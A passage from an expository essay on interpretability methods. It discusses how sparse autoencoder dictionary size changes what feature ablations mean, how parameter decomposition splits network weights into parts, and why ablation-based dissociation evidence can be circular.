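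Whatever the cause, the effects of removing the three features separately add up to more than the effect of removing them together. A researcher who credited each feature with its measured effect would therefore count part of the damage more than once.

### What changes with the size of the dictionary

A researcher must decide how many features to learn before claiming that a feature has one function. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They found that larger dictionaries contain new features, as well as finer versions and combinations of features from smaller dictionaries.

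Smaller dictionaries miss some features that larger ones contain. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768. When Leask and colleagues added such features to the smaller dictionary, its reconstruction usually improved. Some of the information they carried had previously been in the reconstruction error, so removing any of the 768 features would not have affected it.

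A clear example of splitting is a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. Earlier researchers found that a larger dictionary had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Removing the original feature might impair the network's handling of all base64, while removing one of the three might impair only part of it. Because the network is the same in both cases, the loss would be more selective only because the researcher chose a larger dictionary.

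Recombination changes what the loss means. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with two of its six features, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only "blue square". The penalty on strengths favours the larger dictionary because fewer of its features are active at once. Removing a feature from each has these results:

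| Input | Without "blue", from six features | Without "blue square", from nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | Shape remains | Neither remains |
| Blue circle | Shape remains | Both remain |
| Red square | Both remain | Both remain |

With the small dictionary, a researcher could find a double dissociation between colour and shape. In the large one, no single feature represents blue in general, and the dissociations are between particular combinations of colour and shape. The activations are identical in both cases, so they don't show which description matches the later layers. Removing "blue" is better if a later layer uses colour separately from shape, while removing the combination is better if that layer responds only to blue squares.

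Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 learned features, which described each direction using about four simpler features. The Albert Einstein feature, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E, and others. But the simpler features explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain information that the simpler ones don't capture.

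A claim that one feature has one function is therefore incomplete unless it names the dictionary the feature came from. Claim 4 requires a function to hold across different methods of removal, and the choice of dictionary is part of the method. The claim would be much stronger if removing the feature's nearest equivalents in several dictionaries caused the same loss.

### Removing parts of the weights

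In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose dividing up the weights that perform a network's computation, rather than the activations that result from it. They look for components that add up to the network's weights and are individually simple, with only a few needed for any one input. They imagine a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue, possibly spread over many units and several layers. Removing it should change the output only when the network uses that fact.

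In the pentagon network, setting feature 1's column of the weight table *W* to zero removes that feature and leaves the other four at full strength, whereas removing its direction from the activations weakens all four. In a network of this type, Braun and colleagues' method found one component for each feature, with a small error. It also recovered the known mechanisms in two other small networks.

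Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach up, first with stochastic parameter decomposition in 2025 and then with a 2026 version that they applied to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divide each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write another. A second network rates, from 0 to 1, how much the model needs each piece at each token. A piece rated 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and a piece rated 1 must stay. Training pushes the ratings down, so a piece keeps a high rating only if removing it changes the output.

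The unneeded components must also be removable in *any combination*. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why with a decomposition that has a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone. This lookup table has nothing to do with how the network works, but it would pass perfectly if researchers always removed all the other components together. It fails when some of them are left in, because they interfere. The 2025 method tests random combinations, and the 2026 version also searches for the most damaging ones.

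The language model needed an average of 205 pieces per token out of about 10,000 in use. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This avoids one problem with dictionaries, though the pieces themselves could still differ.

In one example, the model read "< u , v" and gave the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece of the model lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the two effects add almost exactly, with separate falls of 1.86 and 1.32 and a joint fall of 3.22. In probability, the pieces seem to overlap because the separate falls add up to 0.69 and the joint fall is only 0.50, but this comes from the scale, since probability has a floor at zero and log-odds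 do not.

The damaged model moved probability to other closing marks, such as ")". So the removed pieces seem to help choose the right kind of bracket, while other parts signal that something needs closing. This is good evidence for claim 1 on one prompt and weak evidence for claim 2.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) obtains separable parts in another way, by training models with few non-zero weights. Like training with a penalty on selectivity, this shows what a network can be like, but not how an ordinary one works.

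### Whether the dissociation is built in

Parameter decomposition uses ablation to define the parts of a network. A part is given a low importance rating on inputs where removing it does no harm, and a high rating on inputs where removing it does. A later finding that removing the part harms performance only on the highly rated inputs therefore mostly repeats the training objective. Two parts needed on different inputs will show a double dissociation whenever the decomposition has succeeded.

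Sparse autoencoders have a milder version of the problem. Their training doesn't involve ablation, but it makes each feature inactive on most inputs. As with the French unit, removing the feature can't cause damage on those inputs, so only the damage on other inputs is informative.

The circularity is more serious the more easily a decomposition can meet its own standard. A lookup table can always pass the test of removing all the unneeded parts together, so passing that test proves nothing about the network. It is much harder to pass when any combination of those parts may be removed, so success would reveal something about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues only partly met this stricter standard. They measured damage by KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, and 25.3 after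 160 steps, by which point the predictions had collapsed. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since a search can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Evidence independent of the training objective would answer the objection better. The small networks with known mechanisms provide some, because their designers knew the right parts beforehand, but they can't show that a language model has such parts.

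Changing what a piece does, instead of removing it, tests a prediction that training never rewarded. Bushnaq and colleagues took a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction to promote the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This supports claim 3, because in the intact model the piece evidently distinguishes emoticons from other uses of the same characters. It does not establish claim 4, because at least five other pieces in the same matrix respond to emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose a favourable example. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

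The biography experiment avoids most of the circularity in another way. The autoencoders had learned their features from general text, and Marks and colleagues judged which were irrelevant by reading what activated them and what they promoted. They then tested the classifier on men and women in both professions, so the results could have contradicted their judgments. The circular version of the experiment, which chose 55 features by their measured effect on gender in the test set, gave nearly the same accuracy.

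For parameter decomposition, the equivalent test would be to predict from a piece's label which new inputs its removal will harm, then check the prediction on a different kind of text and with a different removal method. Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points would show whether it produces the same pieces. Researchers could also decompose a network with random weights, a control that Makelov and colleagues used when testing a trained direction. If the pieces of that network dissociated just as cleanly, the selectivity would come from the method.
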